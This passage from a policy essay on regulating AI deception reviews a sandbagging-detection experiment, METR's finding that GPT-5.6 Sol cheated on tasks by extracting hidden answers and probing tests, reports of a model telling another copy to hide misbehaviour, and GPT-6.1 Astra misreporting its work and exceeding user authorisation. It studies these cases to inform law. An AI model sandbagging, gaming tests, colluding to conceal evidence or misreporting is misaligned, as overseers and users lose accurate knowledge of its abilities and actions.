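| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An auditor who declared all five models benign would have been right about three. After phase one, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbagging models. In phase two they correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging, but became less suspicious of the other, which they had correctly flagged in phase one.

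The most useful technique was fine-tuning on the same kind of task as the test. A single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors ran out of time to try this on every model and task, and a later analysis suggested that doing so would have exposed the second sandbagging model too. But the training sometimes raised the scores of benign models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on other kinds of task, or training the models not to refuse, did not work.

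Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. The experiment also differs from real audits in ways that could make detection harder or easier. The first team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to plan it in a chain of thought that an auditor could read. But hidden ability may be easier to draw out of a model with a password than out of one that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. The results show that competent auditors can fail badly, but they do not measure how often sandbagging happens.

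### One model with three time horizons

Cheating distorts a score in the opposite direction. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run.

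METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

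| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

To see why the counting rule can matter so much, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that would take a person 20 hours. It succeeds legitimately in 40, cheats in 25 and fails in 35. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 53% (40 out of 75) if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. The model's horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

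On the lowest of the three figures, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, but judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

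A company could publish any of these figures and describe its method truthfully. But "270 hours" alone would badly mislead a reader, and "11.3 hours" alone would not show how much the model cheats. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect the amount of cheating, so the cheating rate does not depend only on the model.

### Models that recognise a test

The tests above depend on the assumption that a model behaves much the same during testing as it does elsewhere. That assumption fails if the model can detect testing.

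In one study, researchers showed models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't show that models know when they are being evaluated. They point out that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

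METR's observations are more direct. During its evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had found and shared it, which suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in observed deception is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator knows how the developer trained and monitored the model.

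Developers summarise their own findings in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, roughly the danger that it will act against its developer's intentions, as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A regulator could not tell from these overall verdicts how often either model deceives people or recognises that it is being tested.

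It is also unclear how independent such verdicts are. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most of that model's card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers get only days. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full chain of thought, but under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

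### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has at least once given up a release partly because of such tests. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, and in some of them it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

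NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles. The model had become better at its tasks but worse at reporting on them, so a test that measured only task completion would have favoured the release.

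OpenAI's decision to stop the model's release is good evidence that a developer can measure a model's misreporting well enough to base an expensive decision on it, but weaker evidence that developers will do so regularly. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and the reports of its decision give neither a rate of false reports nor the limit that the model exceeded. The model's overreach alone might have been enough to stop the release. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so another company, or OpenAI under less scrutiny, might have released the model.

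### The case against these measurements

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the sandbagging experiment. They take the risk of deceptive AI seriously but think much of the evidence for it is poor. They compare the field with research in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

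They also object to describing models as believing or wanting things. A language model can play many characters, and they compare it to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how he behaves off stage. This is a serious problem for MASK, because Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying but design the situations to imply it and do not test for it. If a prompt asks for a misleading press statement and the model writes one, the statement contradicts the model's earlier neutral answer, but the model may only be following instructions. According to Scale AI, about half of the disinformation prompts explicitly ask the model to contradict its beliefs, as do 15% to 25% of the other prompts. Together, these prompts make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the whole test.

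Prompts can also produce the behaviour that researchers then report as a finding. In the study that introduced the term "sandbagging" for AI models, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this might show only that models follow instructions. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had applied strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving a model conflicting instructions in a harmless setting, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it vacillates just as much there, the menacing story adds nothing to the finding.

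People also repeat striking anecdotes without their context. In 2023, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Ren and colleagues cite the case as a documented instance of deception without mentioning either fact.

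MASK answers this last objection best. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* also describes anecdotes as insufficient and presents its large set of examples as the remedy. The sandbagging experiment addresses the objection too, since it included benign models for comparison and the researchers knew whether each model was sandbagging. They had trained the models to sandbag, so the experiment can't show how often models do so, but its purpose was to test whether auditors notice.

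Ren and colleagues have evidence about belief from the consistency checks and a follow-up test. In that test, they asked GPT-4o whether it had lied earlier, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This shows that the model could usually still produce the true answer. The result is weaker evidence about intent, because an actor who steps out of character can also tell you which lines were false.

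The objection about prompts matters less to a regulator than to a psychologist. Companies instruct chatbots to protect sales or defend a brand, and a customer who receives a false answer is no better off if the model was playing a role. MASK measures how well a model resists pressure to lie. It cannot predict how often the model will lie in ordinary use, just as a crash test cannot predict how often a car will crash, but the result is still useful to buyers and regulators.

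Some evidence newer than *Lessons from a Chimp* doesn't depend on elaborate stories. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. Evaluators can check both kinds of behavior. The critics' demand for baselines and published rates still applies to these findings, especially to OpenAI's tests.

### Which measurements could support a legal requirement

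Comparing a model's report with the log of what it did is the soundest basis for a legal requirement today. The evaluator does not need a theory of belief or intent. If an agent completes 1,000 test jobs and gives a false account of 50, the rate of false accounts is 5%, with a margin of error from about 3.8% to 6.5%. Another laboratory can repeat the count from the same logs. The method works only if the model cannot alter the logs, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot that takes no actions. It would also count honest confabulation as deception. That is acceptable under a definition based on effect, like the one in the EU Code of Practice, provided the false accounts form a pattern that people believe.

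A MASK score is good enough for a duty to test and publish if the rule fixes the test version, the model's settings and the treatment of evasive answers, but it is not good enough for a pass mark. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 results by hand, they agreed with the automatic scoring in 86.4% of cases. At that rate, about 68 labels in a test of 500 would be open to dispute, while a model that missed a limit by four percentage points would have failed by only 20 answers. A developer could also train its model on the 1,000 public examples, so any official test would need new ones.

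xAI has already tried a limit of this kind on itself. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50%, and a week after publishing the framework it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was intended for coding and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The gap was far too large for measurement error to explain, so in this case the limit failed because the company could excuse itself from it.

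No current method could support a penalty for sandbagging itself. Suppose 6 of 120 models sandbag, and auditors perform as they did in the second phase of the experiment, catching half of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging two-thirds of the others. They would flag 3 sandbagging models and 76 benign ones, so about 96% of the models they flagged would be benign. The true error rates could be very different, but a regulator would need to know them before fining anyone.

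A duty to bring out a model's full ability is more realistic, and it is close to the Code's existing requirement that signatories minimise the risk of sandbagging. The fine-tuning confused the auditors when they judged benign models, but it removed the sandbagging in every case.

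## Explaining the gap and writing a rule on deception

Evaluators can already compare an AI agent's report with the log of what it did, but few rules require them to. Several explanations are possible, and drafting records support some of them, but mostly as reasons for requiring accuracy rather than for leaving out deception.

### The product-safety model

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the AI Act is a type of product-safety law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that in such laws, EU legislators set only "essential requirements". These specify the result a product must achieve or the risk it must address, and technical standards describe how to do so. The approach has worked reasonably well for lifts, machinery and medical devices, where an inspector mainly needs to know whether the product does its job safely.

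The accuracy rule extends the product-safety model to software. The Commission's 2021 proposal made this connection explicit by requiring high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate "in the light of their intended purpose". The product-safety model is therefore a well-documented reason for the rule.

The AI Act's roots in product law explain only part of why it lacks a rule on deception. Products such as lifts do not report on their own inspections, so older product laws had little need for a rule on truthfulness, and the Act's drafters may have inherited that omission. But this is conjecture, and lawmakers did consider deception, since the European Parliament added "deceptive techniques" to the manipulation ban in Article 5. Lawmakers therefore treated deception as something that distorts a person's decision and left it out of the article on performance.

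Product-safety law's approach to risk is also hard to apply to deception. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann compares the Act's high-risk rules to a principle from safety engineering, which is to reduce a risk until the effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit, then accept what is left. A provider can treat errors this way, for example by cutting a system's error rate from 8% to 5% and stopping there. It is less obvious what rate of deception would be acceptable. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for intangible harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

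### NIST's exclusion of speculative risks

NIST says its generative AI profile covers only risks for which there was evidence at the time of writing, which excludes, for example, "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This may be why NIST deleted the draft's passages on deceptive AI, but that is an inference from the timing. The passages were in the April 2024 draft, comments closed on 2 June, and the passages were gone when NIST approved the final text on 25 July.

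"Speculative" doesn't describe the deleted material very well, because the draft cited an experiment on an existing model. In NIST's defence, the researchers had taught that model to deceive, so the experiment did not show that a model would deceive without being taught to. The draft itself called deceptive capabilities an emerging field, and the specific danger it mentioned was that adversaries might prompt a model to deceive.

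Another documented but less discussed reason for the gap is that the public working group that advised NIST limited itself to four topics: governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. NIST says its suggested actions mainly address those topics, which helps explain why so many of them concern watermarks and similar techniques. This does not fully explain the gap, since tests for deception would have fitted under testing before release. NIST also said that future versions may add risks as evidence accumulates.

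### Rules written before the evidence

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most experiments on strategic deception by language models date from late 2023 or later. According to *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, deception has gone from "a speculative concern to an empirically demonstrated risk".

The dates of later rules fit this explanation. The Code of Practice and California's frontier law, both from 2025, explicitly mention deception by models. But both cover only the most capable models, so their scope may explain the difference just as well.

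Timing does not explain two other events well. NIST removed its passages on deception in mid-2024, while the evidence was growing. And when EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, they had years of experiments to draw on but did not add deception to the high-risk requirements. The amendment was mainly meant to delay and simplify the rules, so it was unlikely to add a new duty. Still, timing probably explains the original wording of Article 15 much better than it explains why the wording has not changed.

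### Measurement and intent

Accuracy is easier to measure than honesty, and regulators are used to measuring it. Li and colleagues document this habit among data protection authorities in the UK, Belgium and Sweden and at EU level, and point out that OpenAI and Google also advertise new models by their accuracy. They argue that hardly anyone now questions accuracy as a goal. Their work is good evidence of the habit, but it doesn't show that any drafter considered a rule on deception and rejected it as unmeasurable.

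The AI Act gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Article 15 requires accuracy and also asks the Commission to encourage ways of measuring it, so the legislators were evidently willing to require something before anyone had agreed on how to test it. NIST comes closer to documenting the explanation when it mentions the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety", but it gives this as a difficulty in estimating generative AI risks in general.

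Drafters would also have struggled to find agreed terms. Starace and colleagues describe three streams of research on deceptive AI that share neither definitions nor metrics. Even "sandbagging" has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues use it for a model that gives worse answers to prompts with typing errors or informal wording, which a model could do without hiding anything from an evaluator.

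A documented reluctance at NIST to attribute intent to machines influenced its choice of the word "confabulation". But that choice was about what to call false content, and a rule on deception need not mention intent. *AI Deception* bases its definition on research into signals between animals. A hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds without intending to, and it benefits because they leave it alone. By the same reasoning, the hiring assistant's false line about references could count as deception if it earned the model higher ratings in training. Discomfort about intent therefore explains some of the vocabulary, but the idea that it kept deception out of any rule is conjecture.

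### Compliance cost and lobbying

Concern about cost affected the AI Act's scope. According to Teichmann, the drafters did not extend the high-risk duties to chatbots and similar systems, so as not to "overly stifle innovation". This explains why most chatbots have neither an accuracy duty nor an honesty duty, but not why high-risk systems, whose providers already bear heavy costs, have only an accuracy duty.

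The lobbying is also well documented. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how large technology companies tried to limit the Act's rules on high-risk AI and on the models behind products like ChatGPT. The organisation campaigns against corporate influence, so it is not neutral, but it drew on internal documents. Its later *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

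Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that a few American companies were pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 other participants. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports similar complaints but adds that others praised the process as inclusive, even if its speed and technical difficulty excluded some people.

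None of this shows that lobbyists removed a rule on deception, and the Code's history suggests otherwise. RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* shows that the first draft already listed deception among dangerous capabilities, alongside self-replication and manipulation. Deception is still in the final Code. Lobbying may have weakened the duties attached to it, for example by making it optional to include a model's propensities in the risk tiers. To establish that, someone would have to compare the drafts clause by clause with what the companies asked for.

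### Four views on regulating deception

**Accuracy and harm rules are enough.** This view rests on the fact that the law already punishes fraud, false advertising and dangerous products, whatever technology is involved. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made this point in September 2024 when she said that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books", though she was announcing cases against companies, not arguing against new rules. Teichmann's account of risk regulation adds the economic argument that strict rules for trivial risks cost more than they save. By that argument, regulators should not spend their time on chatbot lies that hurt nobody.

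The weakness of this view is that harm from successful deception is hard to see. An applicant who lost a job to someone with invented references will probably never know it. Rules based on harm work best when the victim notices the harm, and a convincing lie makes that less likely.

**AI systems or their providers need a duty of truthfulness.** Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose in *Truthful AI* that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Nobody would need to prove that the system intended to deceive, or even that it internally represented the statement as false. They think the law can demand more truthfulness from AI than from people, partly because institutions can test a system before and after its release. They also think the standard could rise as the technology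 improves.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about "careless speech" than about blatant falsehoods. Careless speech consists of confident, plausible answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a speaker is indifferent to whether a statement is true. In their view, language models' answers are true only incidentally, because developers optimise the models to be convincing and helpful, with truthfulness as one goal among many.

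They searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few, most of them limited to particular sectors, professions or public bodies. They consider a German case the most promising precedent. In it, the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose that model providers should have a legal duty to minimise careless speech, and that models should draw on a wider and more representative range of sources. A University of Oxford press release (2024) mentions practical steps such as built-in fact checking and confidence scores. In the press release, Wachter says that current incentives reward companies for limiting their liability and making a profit, "rather than making the technology more truthful".

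Both proposals would cover the general chatbots that Article 15 leaves out, but neither targets sandbagging. A model can deliberately fail a hacking task without making any false statement.

**Deception needs rules of its own.** In a survey for the journal *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of their main examples is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to make honest. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England. This deception would have counted in Cicero's favor on a test of how well it played.

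They recommend that regulators treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable-risk by default, under a scheme like the EU's. They also want laws that make companies disclose when people are dealing with a bot, and more funding for research on detecting deception. But nearly any modern language model can write a convincing lie when asked, so a rule triggered by that ability would put almost every chatbot in the strictest classes. A rule based on what a system tends to do would be narrower, but harder to apply before release.

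**Only the most capable models need such rules.** The EU Code and the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois took this approach in practice. The worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system, require dangerous abilities as well as deception, and developers of the most capable models can afford elaborate tests. Anthropic made a similar argument about cost in July 2025, when it proposed a transparency law that would exempt smaller developers.

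*AI Deception* gives this view some support, because it treats capability as one of three factors behind deception, along with incentives and an outside trigger. But it also claims that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since tests have found large differences in honesty between models of similar accuracy.

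A false note from a small model misleads a recruiter as much as one from a large model. Supporters of the capability threshold can reply that consumer law and the AI Act's other rules deal with such cases, but that reply holds only if the first view is right about ordinary products.

### Free speech and who decides what is true

A duty of truthfulness could conflict with free speech, especially in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. A statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, although the state can still punish fraud and ban misleading advertising.

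Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's answers as speech. If courts eventually protect such answers, a rule on false answers about politics or history would be hard to defend. A rule on whether a paid service did the work it claims to have done would be much easier to defend, because it resembles ordinary consumer protection.

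Someone also has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues point out that developers tend to reduce truth to agreement with the training data, which favors claims that appear often online. Checking every answer would require a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge, which does not exist. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to settle how models should be aligned with truth. This could work for vaccine safety or the height of a mountain, but it is hard to see how it would settle whether a tax cut was fair.

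Evans and colleagues warn of a worse possibility, in which political interests capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. The subject is closely tied to politics in the US. On 23 July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework and ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truthful".

Rules on honesty avoid much of this dispute, since a regulator doesn't need a theory of truth to establish whether the hiring assistant contacted a referee. But these rules don't cover sincere error, so a model that repeated a conspiracy theory would comply if it internally represented the theory as true.

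### Three possible rules

The table compares three hypothetical rules. Each would apply whether or not anyone proves that a model intended to deceive.

| | Ban on systematically creating false beliefs | Same behaviour in tests and in use | Duty to test and publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of all AI systems on the market | Providers whose models or systems must pass a test | Developers of general-purpose models, and providers of systems that report on their own work |
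| What breaks the rule | A rate of false beliefs above a set limit | A gap between tests and use above a set limit | A missing, incomplete or false report |
| Evidence an inspector needs | Outputs, logs, and what a reasonable user would believe | Matched results from tests and from real use | The report, the transcripts behind it, and access to repeat the test |
| Result for the hiring assistant | Illegal until the company removes the false line | Legal, because it writes the same line everywhere | Legal if the company publishes how often the line is false |

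### A ban on systematically creating false beliefs

This rule would turn the Code's definition of deception into a duty towards users. Unlike Article 5, it would not require significant harm, so the inspector could act before anyone was hurt.

The word "systematically" needs a numerical limit. Suppose the limit is 1% of outputs, and an inspector compares 500 of a system's reports with its logs. If 12 are false, the measured rate is 2.4% and the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 4.1%, which is over the limit. If only 7 are false, the range is 0.7% to 2.9%, and the inspector cannot prove a breach without a larger sample.

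The inspector also has to show that people would believe the statements. Surveying users would be slow and expensive. A simpler approach is to ask what the reasonable consumer in the FTC's test would conclude from the output. This would also deal with the most obvious way of gaming the rule, which is to replace false sentences with misleading true ones such as "No referee has raised any concerns".

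A company could also stop keeping logs, which would leave the inspector with nothing to compare. The AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, so an EU version of the ban could build on that duty. Other systems would need a similar logging requirement.

A broad ban would cover too much, however. Cicero's false promises are part of the game, and a program that plays poker has to bluff. The ban would also cover sincere errors, such as a medical chatbot giving every patient the same outdated dose, which an accuracy rule would handle better. It would work best if it covered only claims about the system's own work and the records it was given. It would then still prohibit the hiring assistant's notes, whether or not the model confabulated the line, and the used-car chatbot's concealment of a crash recorded in its file.

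The software company could comply by deleting the line whenever the log has no reply from a referee. The model might still tend to report work it has not done, but recruiters would no longer be misled about references.

### A defeat-device rule for AI

Vehicle-emissions law offers a model for dealing with products that behave better during tests. A 2007 EU regulation bans "defeat devices". It defines these as design elements that sense conditions such as speed or temperature to change how the emission controls work, and that make those controls less effective in normal driving. US law has a similar ban.

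The best-known case is Volkswagen's. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of its diesel cars on the road and found far more pollution than in the official tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that switched on the full emission controls only when it detected a test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

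An AI version could prohibit providers from marketing a system that behaves materially differently when it appears to be under test. Unlike Article 15, it would clearly cover both systems that hide bad behaviour and systems that hide an ability.

The Volkswagen case differs from AI in two ways. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software that recognised the test, but a model might learn such behaviour in training without anyone planning it. The AI rule should therefore depend on whether the model behaves differently when tested, not on whether anyone designed it to. Investigators of Volkswagen could also measure the same gas in the laboratory and on the road, but a language model's behaviour depends on the exact wording of each request, so an inspector has to give it the same tasks in the test and in real use. Otherwise a gap might only mean that the test was easier than real work.

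An inspector could take 1,000 real jobs, remove personal data and run each one twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once made to look like ordinary use. Suppose the model gives a false account of its work in 10 of the obvious tests and in 60 of the realistic ones. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the realistic run is still a test, and a model that recognized it as one might behave well in both. Records from actual use avoid this problem, though the inspector would have to obtain them from customers.

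For the most dangerous abilities, an inspector can't compare a test result with what the model does in ordinary use, because nobody wants to find out that way whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The inspector therefore has no such comparison to reveal that a model sandbagged in the test. A duty to bring out the model's full ability, for example through fine-tuning, would be more useful here.

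Companies would probably try to exploit the exceptions, as carmakers did. The emissions rules allow a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine. Some manufacturers used software that reduced exhaust controls when the outside temperature was below about 15°C or above 33°C, and argued that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such software was a defeat device, and that the exception could not justify software that would operate for most of the year under normal conditions.

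An AI rule would also need exceptions, because evaluators often deliberately test a version without the safeguards that customers get. A company could then describe an embarrassing gap as a safety feature. It could also train the model to ignore the signs that inspectors are known to use, or change the model after the test.

The hiring assistant shows the main limit of this rule. It complies because it writes "references checked" in every note, both in tests and in real use.

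### A duty to test for deception and publish the results

This duty would not set a limit on deception, so a company could comply while selling a product that often misleads people. Its advantage is that companies could start now. For systems that do work and then report on it, companies could publish the share of reports that contradict the log.

The cost would be modest for a small company. If checking a note against the log takes two minutes, checking a sample of 300 notes takes ten hours. Tests that put a model under pressure to lie are more expensive and depend more on interpretation, so it would make sense to require them only from developers of general-purpose models.

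A company could make its figure look better by choosing easy tasks, adding an honesty instruction that customers do not get, or publishing the best of many runs. The rule would have to fix the settings and the version, require some test tasks that the company has not seen, and make the company keep the transcripts so that an inspector could repeat the analysis. It would also have to define its terms, because researchers do not yet agree on them.

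Publishing these rates could also penalise the companies that check most thoroughly. Suppose two companies' models each give a false account in 5% of jobs. One company's checks catch 80% of these and the other's catch 20%, so they publish rates of 4% and 1%, and the company with the weaker checks looks four times as honest. To correct for this, the rule could require each company to plant some false accounts in the sample and publish the share its reviewers found. Dividing the published rate by that share gives 5% for both companies, if the planted accounts are as hard to spot as the models' own and the reviewers don't flag any true accounts as false.

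The effect on the hiring assistant depends on who has to publish. If only the model's developer does, its report might cover coding tasks but not reference checks. If the software company must publish too, it has to compare the notes with its call records and report that all 1,000 were false. It could legally keep selling the assistant, but few employers would buy it. If the company falsely reported a rate of zero, the dispute would be about the company's honesty, and regulators already have laws for that.

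### Amendments, standards and bills

No recent measure fully adopts any of these rules. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act contains none of them, and the planned European standard on accuracy is still only a short description that does not mention deception.

Article 5, with its condition of significant harm, is still the closest thing to a general ban on deception. The US purchasing policy of December 2025 comes closest to a duty of truthfulness, but it binds companies only through their federal contracts. The nearest equivalents to a defeat-device rule are the Code's duty to minimise sandbagging and the Commission's non-binding example of a system that stops its bad behaviour while it is being evaluated.

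Lawmakers have gone furthest towards a publication duty. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and Illinois also requires an audit. A developer could comply with all three laws without publishing how often its model lies to ordinary users. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the act could replace some or all of these state duties.

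An earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, deals more directly with deception by models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The programme would study incidents including "scheming behavior", which the bill defines to include a system deceiving its designers or operators by hiding its true capabilities. This resembles a duty to test for sandbagging, except that the government would run the programme. The bill would not apply to the company that sells the hiring assistant unless that company had also developed one of these advanced systems.

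In the EU, revising the Code may be the quickest route, since the AI Act allows codes of practice to be updated without new legislation. A revised Code could require signatories to measure how often their models misreport their own work and to include the rate in the Model Report. That would give the AI Office comparable figures for the first time, but it would bind only the companies that sign.
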